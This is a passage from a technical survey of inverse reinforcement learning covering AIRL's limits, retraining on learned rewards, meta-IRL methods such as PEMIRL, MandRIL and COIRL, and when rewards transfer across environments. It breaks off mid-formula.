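The rank condition also does not guarantee that the reward can be identified. AIRL's reward has to be consistent with the effects of each action separately, and the differences between actions identify it. Zhang and colleagues' proof averages over the actions first, which removes those differences. In a world with two states where every action leads to the other state, P − I has rank 1, as required, but the demonstrator's choices have no effect and so cannot show which state she prefers.

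The rank condition can also fail when AIRL can recover the reward. The three-state world with waiting satisfies all of Fu and colleagues' conditions, but the agent can never leave s₁ or s₂, so the rank is 1 instead of 2. The rank condition is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for AIRL to recover the reward. Random dynamics would usually identify the reward because different actions would have different effects, but that is a separate argument. Rank conditions for several demonstrators keep the actions separate.

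### Rewards that cannot train a new policy

This theory assumes that training has reached its ideal end point. In practice, a learned reward may fail even when the environment has not changed. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) describes an independent test of AIRL in Fu and colleagues' maze, averaged over nine retraining runs. The policy that AIRL trained alongside its state-only reward scored −5.43 in the source maze, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. But new policies trained on the finished reward scored only −27.3 in the same maze. After the wall moved, they scored −22.7, while training on the true reward gave −6.59.

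This contrasts sharply with Fu and colleagues' result, so AIRL's success in the maze evidently depends on the implementation. Zhang and colleagues point to the choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm. They compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's trajectories, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which also reuses old ones. They used each algorithm both to learn the reward and to retrain a policy on it, in three pairs of mazes and with two altered ants.

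Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whether SAC or PPO was used for retraining. Rewards learned with PPO came close to the ceiling in all five tests after retraining with SAC, but were competitive only in the simplest maze after retraining with PPO. A poor transfer score can therefore come from either the reward learning or the retraining.

A more general explanation is that the discriminator only has to be accurate on the steps that the current policy takes, and by the end of training that policy behaves much like the demonstrator. A new policy starts by acting at random and often reaches states where the reward is out of date or was never accurate. Fu and colleagues knew that a reward can "forget" what an earlier policy learned from it, so they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations to reduce the problem.

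A reward that is wrong in only one place can still produce poor policies. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* includes a hand-made reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Neither a random policy nor an expert is likely to go there, so the error is easy to miss in testing. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 in the source maze, worse than those trained on AIRL's state-only reward.

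McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied retraining failures more systematically, but with rewards learned from preferences instead of demonstrations. Their learner receives pairs of short trajectory segments, with a label for each pair that shows which segment is better. It assumes that the probability of preferring the first is

exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) )

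where R₁ and R₂ are the segments' total rewards. A computer generated the labels from the true reward using this same formula, so a mistaken model of human judgement cannot explain the failures.

The experiment uses two policies. The *sampler* trains on the reward while the learner is still improving it, and supplies new segments for comparison. The *relearner* comes from retraining on the finished reward in the same environment. The researchers scored both policies under the true reward. In HalfCheetah, they trained the sampler for a total of one million to eight million steps, but kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each.

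Training the samplers for longer improved their running but made the relearners perform worse. After eight million steps, most of the segments showed good running, while after one million they covered a much wider range of performance. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward trained on the better segments could distinguish good runs from one another but was a poor guide for an agent just starting to learn. If so, demonstrations may pose a similar risk, since they mostly show good behaviour.

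The second experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward by staying in the inner one. Samplers rarely visited the outer room, and the reward networks sometimes gave parts of it spuriously high scores. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. Averaging five networks reduced the spurious scores, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' own performance barely changed, so evaluating only the samplers would not have revealed the improvement.

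Retraining on a reward learned from preferences does not always fail. In a simpler grid, McKinney and colleagues found that extra training did not clearly harm the relearners. In the maze from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, new policies trained on a preference-based reward scored −5.57 before the wall moved and −5.04 afterwards, about as well as policies trained on the true reward.

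### Making learned rewards retrainable

In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found the same failure with demonstrations. They gave an adversarial method 100 trajectories from each of several simulated robots and let the discriminator see only states. When they trained new policies on the final rewards in the source environment, the hopper, walker and humanoid stopped improving while still performing poorly, and the ant's score was negative.

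They blame a shortcut that makes modern methods practical. Older algorithms, including Abbeel and Ng's, fully train a policy every time the reward changes. Adversarial methods usually make only a small improvement to the existing policy before changing the reward again. This saves a lot of training, but nothing in the procedure checks whether the reward could train a policy from scratch.

Sapora and colleagues' method, IRL++, keeps the shortcut but trains the discriminator on trajectories from all past policies, not just recent ones. It also averages five discriminators, each with its own policy, and occasionally restarts a policy from random parameters so that the training data still include the mistakes of untrained policies. New policies trained on the resulting rewards performed much better, although the walker and ant still learned slowly.

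To speed up retraining, EvIL adds shaping back, although AIRL tries to remove it. EvIL searches for a potential that helps new policies learn quickly by trying random variations, training a policy with each, and moving towards those that work best. The added term depends on the states before and after a step, not on the action, so it does not credit an action for a result it no longer produces.

Sapora and colleagues tested transfer first by replacing 5% of the agent's actions with random ones, and then by changing the robots' limb lengths and joint ranges, with ten variations of each robot. EvIL did better than IRL++ in both tests, and IRL++ did better than behavioural cloning, but they did not include AIRL in the comparison.

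The search for a potential took 300 rounds with 64 candidates each, or 19,200 partial training runs. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that running this search in the real world would probably use more resources than it saved, so they recommend it for problems with a reasonably accurate simulator that takes little compute to run.

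## Meta-inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a new task's reward from one demonstration

AIRL and the methods that followed it learn one reward at a time and need many demonstrations for each. Sapora and colleagues, for instance, used 100 trajectories per robot. If a robot arm has to push a mug to a different spot every day, collecting 100 demonstrations for every spot is wasteful, because only the goal changes. A person who had watched many such pushes could work out a new spot from just one more.

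*Meta-inverse reinforcement learning* (meta-IRL) also aims to reduce the number of demonstrations a new task needs. It applies meta-learning, which uses many related tasks to make the next one quicker to learn. During *meta-training*, the learner trains on demonstrations of many tasks. At *meta-test* time, it receives one or a few demonstrations of a new task and must infer the reward. ELIRL's shared basis served a similar purpose, but its learner had to be given the features, the dynamics and the task each demonstration belonged to.

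*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) presents PEMIRL (probabilistic embeddings for meta-inverse reinforcement learning), which needs none of these, although its learner does need to practise in the environment. PEMIRL trains on demonstrations without task labels, then infers a new task's reward from a single demonstration.

### A hidden context behind each demonstration

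PEMIRL assumes that every task has a *context*, m, a short list of numbers that the learner does not observe. In a maze, m might be the position of the goal. The true reward, r(s, a, m), depends on the context, while the states, actions and dynamics are the same in every task. For each demonstration, m is drawn at random from an unknown distribution p(m), and the demonstrator follows an entropy-regularised policy for the reward in that context.

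The learner trains three neural networks. An inference network, q(m | τ), estimates the context m that a trajectory τ was generated under. A reward network, f(s, a, m), scores a step in a given context, and a policy, π(a | s, m), chooses actions for that context. As in AIRL, the reward network is split into a state reward and a potential, but both also depend on m.

At meta-test time, the learner feeds the new demonstration to the inference network, samples a context m̂ from its output and fixes it in the reward network. This gives a reward function for the new task, which can be used to train a policy from scratch. The demonstration only has to determine the context, because the rest of the reward, such as how much distance from the goal matters compared with speed, comes from the training tasks. One demonstration can therefore be enough, provided that the new task differs from the training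 tasks only in ways the context can represent.

### Making sure the reward uses the context

Nothing so far stops the learner from ignoring m and fitting one reward to all the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues prevent this by maximising the *mutual information* between the context and the trajectories that the learned reward produces:

I(m; τ) = E[ log p_θ(m | τ) − log p(m) ]

Here θ stands for the reward network's parameters, and p_θ(m | τ) is the probability of a context given a trajectory produced under the learned reward. Suppose an ant must run forwards in half the tasks and backwards in the other half. If the reward does not depend on m, each context has probability ½ given any trajectory, so the mutual information is 0. If the ant always runs in the direction that m specifies, the trajectory determines the context, and the mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69.

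The learner cannot compute p_θ(m | τ), so the inference network has to approximate it. Yu and colleagues therefore combine three aims: high mutual information, trajectories that match the demonstrator's in every context, and an inference network that matches p_θ(m | τ). They measure each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = E_p[log p − log q], which is zero when two distributions are identical. With equal weights on the three aims, the unknown log p_θ(m | τ) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Apart from a constant, the learner then has to maximise

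−E_m[ D( p_E(τ | m) ‖ p_θ(τ | m) ) ] + E_{m, τ∼p_θ}[ log q_ψ(m | τ) ]

where p_E is the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories and ψ stands for the inference network's parameters.

The first term is maximum-entropy IRL for each context. It is highest when every trajectory is as likely under the learned reward as it is for the demonstrator. AIRL's discriminator optimises this term, with m as an extra input. To evaluate the second term, the learner draws a context, produces a trajectory under the reward for that context, and checks how much probability the inference network assigns to the original context. For the ant, this term is log ½, or −0.69, if the network has to guess, and 0 if it is always right.

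The second term may also distort the reward. Its gradient increases the reward of trajectories from which the inference network infers the context unusually well compared with other trajectories for the same context. A demonstrator heading for one of two neighbouring goals has no reason to make her choice obvious from the start, but this term favours a reward that would make her do so. Yu and colleagues gave the term a weight of only 0.1 in their experiments, which should limit the problem.

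Training repeats six steps:

1. Draw two batches of demonstrations, and infer a context for each demonstration in the first batch. These contexts stand in for samples from the unknown p(m).
2. Run the policy with the inferred contexts, keeping each one fixed for a whole trajectory.
3. Train the inference network to recover the contexts from the policy's trajectories.
4. Adjust the reward to increase the second term of the objective.
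5. Infer contexts for the second batch, and adjust the reward again so that the discriminator can better tell these demonstrations from the policy's trajectories.
6. Improve the policy using the discriminator's output.

The objective requires trajectories produced under the learned reward, but steps 3 and 4 use the policy's trajectories instead. Yu and colleagues prove that the two have the same distribution if the dynamics are deterministic and the policy is optimal for the current reward. During adversarial training, the policy is usually not optimal for the current reward.

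### Policies and rewards in a changed environment

Yu and colleagues used four simulated tasks. A point had to go around a barrier to a goal, an ant had to run forwards or backwards, a robot arm had to sweep an object to a target, and another arm had to push a mug to a target. In every task except the ant's, meta-training covered 100 goals and meta-testing covered 30 new ones.

For comparison, they gave the same kind of inference network to two imitation methods. Meta-IL trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, and Meta-InfoGAIL adds a discriminator. They also trained ordinary AIRL on all the demonstrations together. The average returns after a single demonstration, with the environment unchanged, were:

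| Method | Point maze | Ant | Sweeper | Mug pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, no context | −18.2 | 127.6 | −152.8 | −51.6 |
| Meta-IL | −6.7 | 218.5 | −89.0 | −28.1 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.7 | 871.9 | −87.1 | −27.6 |
| PEMIRL | −7.4 | 846.2 | −74.2 | −27.2 |
| Demonstrator | −5.2 | 968.8 | −50.9 | −23.4 |

AIRL did badly because it learned something like the average of the tasks. PEMIRL did about as well as Meta-InfoGAIL, so these results give little reason to learn a reward if the environment never changes.

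The more important tests used Fu and colleagues' shifted maze and disabled ant. The learner saw one demonstration in the normal environment before the researchers altered it. They then either reused the trained policy or trained a new one on the inferred reward:

| Method | What carries over | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-IL | Policy | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | Policy | −29.4 | −51.1 |
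| PEMIRL | Policy | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| AIRL | Reward | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | Discriminator output as reward | −29.7 | −38.7 |
| PEMIRL | Reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | True reward known | −5.4 | 331.2 |

The two PEMIRL rows make the most informative comparison because the policy and the reward came from the same method and demonstrations. The policy failed in both environments, but a new policy trained with the reward got most of the way to expert performance in the maze. The disabled ant walked in the demonstrated direction but earned less than half of the expert's return, as it had with AIRL's reward for a single task. In the videos on Yu and colleagues' project page, the point controlled by Meta-IL gets stuck at the moved wall.

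Retraining was not much slower than with the true reward, taking 5.4 million simulated steps instead of 4 million in the maze and 18 million instead of 15 million for the ant. Like Fu and colleagues, Yu and colleagues also trained the discriminator on samples from earlier policies, which may have helped.

### Objections from the reviewers

One of the paper's three reviewers at NeurIPS (2019) thought that the tests required very little generalisation. New goals in the maze were probably close to training goals, and the ant had only two tasks in total, so there was no unseen task to infer. The disabled-ant experiment therefore tests whether a reward still works under new dynamics, but it shows only that the inference network can choose between two familiar tasks.

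Another reviewer objected that the comparison favours PEMIRL because only the goals varied during meta-training. If the barrier had also moved between training tasks, a meta-imitation policy might have learned to go around it on either side. This is a good objection to the size of PEMIRL's advantage, and Yu and colleagues did not test it. But a learned reward is most valuable when the new environment differs in a way nobody thought to include in training.

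A reviewer also questioned whether the mutual-information term was needed, arguing that training already pushes the discriminator to use the context because it makes demonstrations easier to recognise. The reviewer suggested training the inference network through the discriminator instead. Yu and colleagues report that without the term, the return in the shifted maze fell from −14.1 to −39.2. But in the published training loop, only this term updates the inference network, so removing it may also have left that network untrained, which the reviewer had not proposed.

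In these extra tests, PEMIRL scored −10.6, −14.1 and −15.4 with one, three and five numbers in the context. The true number was three. All three scores are puzzlingly lower than the main result of −9.0, but they are still far better than the −28.6 of the best policy-reuse method, so the broad conclusion doesn't depend on choosing the right number.

Reviewers also asked about random dynamics, which the proofs exclude. Yu and colleagues added random movements with a standard deviation of 1 cm to a 60 by 100 cm maze. PEMIRL scored −17.4 and Meta-IL −30.6. This result is reassuring for slight noise, but it doesn't show how PEMIRL performs when chance strongly affects where the demonstrator ends up, so that one trajectory may be a poor guide to her goal.

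### Learning a starting point instead of a context

PEMIRL represents what is new about a task in a few numbers. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the new demonstrations change the whole reward network, but start it from parameters that meta-training has made easy to adapt. Their method, MandRIL, splits the demonstrations of each training task i into two sets. It uses the first to adapt the common starting point θ,

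φ_i = θ − α ∇L_i^train(θ)

where L is the maximum-entropy loss and α is the step size. It then measures the loss of the adapted reward on the second set, and chooses θ to minimise

Σ_i L_i^test( θ − α ∇L_i^train(θ) )

MandRIL's starting point, θ, may be a poor reward for every task, as long as a few gradient steps turn it into a good one. Pre-training one reward on all the tasks instead looks for parameters that already work fairly well everywhere. For a linear model with a quadratic loss, taking a few steps from θ is equivalent to assuming a Gaussian prior centred on θ. This is much like Gleave and Habryka's penalty on distance from the average weights. Xu and colleagues describe the equivalence as a coarse approximation for neural networks.

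The method is computationally demanding because each gradient requires the optimal maximum-entropy policy for the current reward, and meta-training must also differentiate through that calculation. It needs known dynamics and a state space small enough to solve. It also needs demonstrations grouped by task, which PEMIRL does not.

Xu and colleagues tested MandRIL on rewards that take images as input. In SpriteWorld, an agent crosses varied terrain to reach one object while avoiding two others. The researchers gave the learner demonstrations in one layout and scored the reward it inferred in another, with the same objects rearranged, so memorising the demonstrated path would not help. With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL lost less true reward than the alternatives. Learning from scratch caught up at about 20 demonstrations. Pre-training on all the tasks did worse than learning from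 scratch.

They then used simulated houses, where the agent had to go to a target or carry an object from one place to another. The success rates after five demonstrations, in per cent, were:

| Method | Carry, known houses | Navigate, known houses | Carry, new houses | Navigate, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| IRL, pre-trained on all tasks | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
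| IRL from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |
| MandRIL after adaptation | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |

MandRIL started from a poor reward, but adaptation made it the best of the group. The benefit was about eight to ten percentage points for carrying tasks and very small for navigation, where IRL from scratch was already strong. Learning from scratch had an advantage here because the learner saw every first-person view in the house, more than 2,000 images on average, which is a lot of data for five demonstrations.

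### When the learner can observe the context

Sometimes the context is known and doesn't have to be inferred. A doctor treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may aim for different blood pressures depending on the patient's age and weight, which are in the patient's records. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, learn a map from such an observed context c to a reward. The map can then give a reward for a new patient without a new demonstration.

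In the linear version of their method, COIRL, the reward in context c is

R_c(s) = (cᵀW) · φ(s)

The entries of c are non-negative and add up to 1, so each row of W holds the feature weights for one basic type of patient and c gives the mixture. For a patient with c = (0.7, 0.3), the weights are 0.7 times the first row plus 0.3 times the second. The dynamics may also depend on c, but they have to be known or estimated separately.

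To learn W, COIRL minimises the amount by which some policy could beat the demonstrator under the learned reward, averaged over contexts:

Loss(W) = E_c[ max over π of (cᵀW) · ( μ_c(π) − μ_c* ) ]

where μ_c* is the demonstrator's feature expectations. The loss is never negative, and it is zero only if the demonstrator is optimal in every context. It is also convex, so the learner can't get stuck in a poor local solution. At each step, it finds the best policy for the current reward, then reduces the weight of features that this policy collects more of than the demonstrator. All-zero weights would also give a loss of zero, which is the old degeneracy problem again, and the main algorithm avoids them by rescaling W to length 1 after every update. One demonstration per training context is enough, because random errors average out over the contexts.

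Belogolovsky and colleagues used a sepsis simulator built from hospital records to compare COIRL with behavioural cloning that also used the context. COIRL earned nearly as much reward for new patients as for those in the training set, even with little data. The cloned policy matched the demonstrator almost perfectly on the training patients but did poorly on new ones until it had far more demonstrations. COIRL had the simulator's true dynamics to plan with, whereas the cloned policy only received a summary of them as an extra input. For real doctors' decisions, the researchers had no true reward, so they could measure only how often the learned policy chose the doctor's action.

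If the context is observed, the new task doesn't need a demonstration, but the context has to include everything that affects the demonstrator's priorities. If two patients with identical records have asked for different levels of intervention, COIRL gives them the same reward. A context inferred from a demonstration could in principle distinguish them, because their doctors would act differently.

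### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends PEMIRL to large populations, such as a city's taxi drivers. It keeps PEMIRL's hidden context and mutual-information term, but treats each agent as responding to how all the others are distributed over the states, so the learner does not have to model every pair of agents.

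Liu and Zhang recently tested PEMIRL on their nine navigation and manipulation tasks, using code from *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It succeeded only 11.0% of the time on average, ranging from 0.7% in block stacking to 34.2% in opening a drawer. They attribute the low success rate to the demands of meta-training across many tasks within a fixed budget.

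This does not contradict the results in the altered maze, because Liu and Zhang included the target task in meta-training and measured how well the learner performed it, instead of retraining a policy on a reward inferred for an unseen task. Their manipulation tasks also differ in their dynamics, which PEMIRL's model does not allow for, and PEMIRL was the only method whose policy did not start from behavioural cloning. Still, the result suggests that meta-training is a poor choice for someone who cares about a single task. Liu and Zhang's own method performed much better on the target task, but they acknowledge that its reward, which changes along with the policy, cannot train a new policy from scratch.

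*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-tested recent result on inferring a reusable reward. Unlike standard IRL, it assumes that the true rewards of the training tasks are known. For each task, the training data contain some behaviour and a separate set of states labelled with their rewards. One network turns the behaviour into a task description, much like PEMIRL's context, and another uses this description to predict the reward of any state. Training minimises the squared prediction error, so the method needs no discriminator and no model of how the demonstrator chooses actions.

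As a result, the behaviour need not be a competent demonstration. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, the only behaviour available was a gesture towards the goal. Schwarzer and colleagues trained new policies on the inferred rewards, and these policies eliminated an average of 82% of the initial distance to the goal, compared with 90% for training on the true reward. Imitation methods made no progress. In a simpler reaching task, the method also worked well with a single demonstration in which the arm acted at random 87% of the time.

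Unlike adversarial training, this method lets researchers check the reward in states from any region a new policy might explore. When the labels didn't cover all these regions, some inferred rewards had false peaks that policies exploited. With poor demonstrations of the pick-and-place task, the score was 0.78 for 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, but 0.02 for 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each.

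The method also handles ambiguous behaviour better in principle. Training with squared error leads the network to predict the average of the rewards that could explain the behaviour, and Schwarzer and colleagues prove that the optimal policy for this average has the highest expected true return. PEMIRL draws one context and trains on that, so it can train for the wrong goal when a demonstration fits two. However, Schwarzer and colleagues did not compare their method with PEMIRL or change the dynamics before retraining. Their method also needs known rewards for training, and most people turn to IRL because they cannot write down the rewards.

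### Tasks outside the training distribution

All these methods assume that the new task resembles the training tasks, and PEMIRL, MandRIL and supervised reward inference explicitly assume that it comes from the same distribution. If the new task doesn't resemble them, how badly a method fails depends largely on how much of the reward the new demonstration can change.

In PEMIRL, a new demonstration can change only the context. If someone demonstrated running sideways to the system trained on ants running forwards and backwards, the inference network would still produce a context, perhaps the one for running forwards. The new policy could then score highly on the inferred reward while doing the wrong task, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the mistake. A sensible precaution would be to train a policy on the inferred reward in the source environment and check that it reproduces the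 demonstration. FLAIR makes a similar check before it reuses its existing strategies.

MandRIL can adjust every parameter, so enough demonstrations can in principle move the parameters far from their initial values. Xu and colleagues tested it on SpriteWorld objects that were absent from meta-training, and it still did better than the alternatives. But these tasks, like the earlier ones, had one goal and two obstacles, so they didn't test MandRIL on a new kind of reward.

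COIRL has no demonstration to correct it. Belogolovsky and colleagues do give a bound for the related shortcut of reusing policies from known contexts instead of planning again. If the dynamics are the same in all contexts, the learner can combine the old policies by choosing, in each state, the action that any of them values most under the new reward. The value lost is then at most

2φ_max/(1 − γ) × (largest difference between an entry of c and the same entry of the nearest known context)

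where φ_max limits the size of the rewards. With φ_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, a difference of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 2, when no policy can be worth more than 10. At a difference of 0.5, the bound reaches 10 and guarantees almost nothing. Even this assumes that the map from contexts to rewards is correct, and training contexts from one part of the range may say little about its shape elsewhere.

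## How many environments it takes to identify a transferable reward

Meta-IRL needs new tasks to resemble the training tasks. When the task stays the same but the dynamics change, the learner must instead identify which of the many rewards that fit the demonstrations will still work in the new environment. AIRL and PEMIRL narrow the choice by making the reused reward a function of the state alone. Without that restriction, demonstrations from one environment are generally not enough to identify a transferable reward, however many there are, but two environments can be enough if they differ in the right way.

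### What one demonstrator leaves open

Suppose the learner knows the dynamics P and the exact probability with which an entropy-regularised demonstrator takes each action in each state. Cao and colleagues proved that a reward on states and actions fits this policy exactly when it has the form

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where the sum runs over next states and v can be any function of the state. Whichever v the learner picks, it becomes the demonstrator's value function under the resulting reward. The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over next states. The n values of v, one per state, are the ones that no amount of data from a single demonstrator can settle.

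This ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment does not change. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in the source environment, every reward that fits an entropy-regularised demonstrator ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

### No guarantee after a change of dynamics or discount factor

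Skalse and Abate also prove that this guarantee no longer holds once the dynamics change. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, which adds to the ambiguity. Behaviour depends only on an action's average reward over the next states it may lead to, so a learner cannot tell how the reward is divided among them.

One example is a grid whose edges wrap around. In the source environment the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other three actions work the same way. One possible reward gives 1 for any step with a rightward component and −1 for any step with a leftward one. Another gives −1 for a step straight right and 2 for a rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Both average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for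 trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go up or down, so they produce identical behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor there are no diagonal steps, so the second reward sends the agent left.

The general theorem covers any change in the dynamics, however small, even if it affects only one state. Skalse and Abate use a scale from 0 to 1 to measure how differently two rewards rank policies. Whatever policy the demonstrator follows, two rewards that both fit that policy can be at the maximum distance of 1 in the new environment.

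A tiny change can do so much damage because the theorem puts no limit on the size of a reward. If the agent slips only once in a hundred moves, the misleading reward has to give 199 for a rightward diagonal to make up for the −1 it gives for going straight. This reward fits the demonstrations perfectly, but few people would consider it plausible.

Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem through ordinary shaping. Suppose an agent can go from s₀ to s₂ directly or by way of s₁. Adding 90 to the reward for the step from s₀ to s₁ and subtracting 100 from the reward for the step from s₁ to s₂ doesn't change the detour's return at γ = 0.9, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. At γ = 0.95, it makes the detour worse by 5, and scaling up both numbers can make this loss arbitrarily large. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem arises in every environment where the agent's choice of action can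 affect the next state.

### The rank condition for two environments

A second demonstrator with the same reward but different dynamics can rule out many of these candidates. In the three-state world that illustrated AIRL, L led to the rewarding state s₁ and R to the worthless s₂, and a reward of 9 for taking L fitted the demonstrator's behavior as well as the true reward did. If L instead leads to s₂ and R to s₁, a second demonstrator takes R. The reward for taking L predicts that she would take L, so the learner can discard it.

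In general, the learner can add a shaping term without detection only if it is a valid shaping term in both environments. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the n by n matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let γ₁ and γ₂ be the discount factors. Place the blocks

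[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ   I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

on top of one another, one for each action. The two demonstrators' policies determine a reward on states and actions up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1.

The n columns on the left generate all the shaping terms of one environment, and the n on the right generate those of the other. Any linear combination of the left columns that equals one of the right columns is a shaping term the environments share, and each independent shared term lowers the rank by one. The environments always share the constants, so the rank is at most 2n − 1, and the condition is met exactly when they share no other shaping terms.

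The three-state world and its swapped version fail this test, with a rank of 4 instead of 5. The second demonstrator shows whether s₁ or s₂ is better. But both demonstrators leave s₀ at once and never return, so adding the same number to the rewards of both actions there doesn't change either demonstrator's behavior.

Two demonstrators in the same environment are also enough to identify the reward if they have different discount factors and the actions have sufficiently varied effects. Rolland and colleagues point out that this requirement on the actions is the same one under which a single demonstrator is enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state.

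The rank condition is often easy to satisfy. It held for all 100 pairs of randomly generated environments that Rolland and colleagues tried, each with 18 states and five actions. It also held for a 100-cell grid where the agent moved at random 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. The reward recovered there matched the true one up to a constant. However, these tests used the demonstrators' exact policies, which a learner never has in practice.

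### Rewards that transfer without being identified

Some rewards cannot be identified from any number of demonstrators. A taxi driver may hate rain, but her choice of route doesn't affect the weather, so it cannot reveal that she hates it. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable when the state includes an *exogenous variable*, one that changes independently of both the agent's actions and the rest of the state.

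This ambiguity rarely matters for reuse. If a planner's learned reward wrongly includes a love of rain, it will still choose the right route in any city where the driver can't control the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition for transfer to a particular environment. Every reward that fits the existing demonstrators will work there if and only if adding a demonstrator in that environment would not narrow down the reward further.

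One test of this used a grid where the state included the direction of the wind, which pushed the agent an extra step. The reward was not identifiable, but four demonstrators with different wind patterns were enough for transfer to any other pattern. A second test used a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, with productivity as the exogenous variable. The matrix had a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Even so, the reward learned from two settings with mild productivity shocks transferred to a third with much larger ones.

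When Rolland and colleagues restricted the firm's reward to a weighted sum of its sales, capital and investment, the two demonstrators' behavior was enough to identify the reward exactly. Hand-made features are a limitation in many of the methods described so far, but here they removed an ambiguity that more data could not have removed.

### A counterexample with two states

The rank condition is either met or not, but two environments may almost share a second shaping term. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated dynamics can change the rank, and they give a safety margin. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that small errors in the estimated policies can be just as damaging, even if the dynamics are known perfectly.

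Their example has two states and two actions, both numbered 0 and 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The learner sees demonstrators in two environments:

- In environment A, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does.
- In environment B, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this to 0.25 + β.

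Suppose the learner infers the true reward with its sign reversed, so that state 1 is worth −1. In environment A, this reward fits perfectly because the actions have no consequences, so the demonstrator chooses at random under either reward. In environment B, she has a slight reason to avoid action 0 in state 0. If β is 0.01, she takes action 1 there about 50.2% of the time, compared with about 49.8% under the reversed reward. Her policy is about 0.0001 short of optimal under the reversed reward. The learner would need to observe roughly 200,000 of her choices in state 0 to tell the two rewards apart reliably.

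The rank condition still holds for every β above zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this by showing that a determinant equals βγ(1 − γ), which is positive but only 0.0009 when β is 0.01.

Now put the agent in a third environment, where action 0 keeps it in state 0, action 1 takes it to state 1, and it can never leave state 1. A policy trained on the true reward moves to state 1 with a probability of about 79% at each step. A policy trained on the reversed reward does so only about 4% of the time. It loses 4.81 out of a possible 16.2, counting the bonus for randomness. (The formula printed in the paper describes slightly different dynamics, which would give a loss of about 1.1. The version described here reproduces the published figure, so the formula probably contains a misprint.)

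One source environment usually leads to state 0 and the other to state 1, but this difference does not help the learner identify the reward, because the agent's actions barely affect the next state in either environment. If β were exactly zero, the two environments would have identical sets of shaping terms. To be useful, a second environment has to change what the actions do, not just where the agent tends to end up.

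### Measuring the difference by an angle

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with *principal angles*, which measure how two flat surfaces are oriented relative to each other. With two states, the surfaces are like two pages of an open book. Each page represents the shaping terms of one environment, and the spine represents the constants, which belong to both. The first principal angle is always zero because the pages meet at the spine. The second is the angle between the pages. With more states there are more dimensions and more angles, but the second still measures how close the environments come to sharing a shaping term other than a constant.

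The error in a learned reward is the difference between it and the true reward. Each environment has a subspace of errors that its demonstrator cannot reveal. With perfect data from both environments, the only errors left are those in both subspaces, which are constants and therefore harmless. With imperfect data, the error can lie anywhere close to both subspaces. When the angle between the subspaces is large, every such error is close to a constant, but when the angle is small, an error can be far from any constant and the learned reward may be badly wrong. In the two-state example, the angle is about 0.4 degrees when β is 0.01 and about 36 degrees when β is 0.75, the largest value allowed.

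Their theorem for two demonstrators makes this precise. Suppose each demonstrator's policy is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, and let θ₂ be the second principal angle between their environments. Then in any environment with the same states and actions, a policy trained on the learned reward loses at most

ε̂ / ( ησ sin²(θ₂/2) )

of true reward, where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. When ε̂ is zero, this reduces to the rank condition. Otherwise the angle matters a great deal. Dividing by sin²(θ₂/2) multiplies the bound by about 11 in the two-state example with β = 0.75, and by nearly 100,000 with β = 0.01. With more than two demonstrators, the theorem uses the pair whose environments have the largest second angle.

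The other theorem needs only one demonstrator but covers only similar environments. It limits the loss to

(2/η) × max( 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max )

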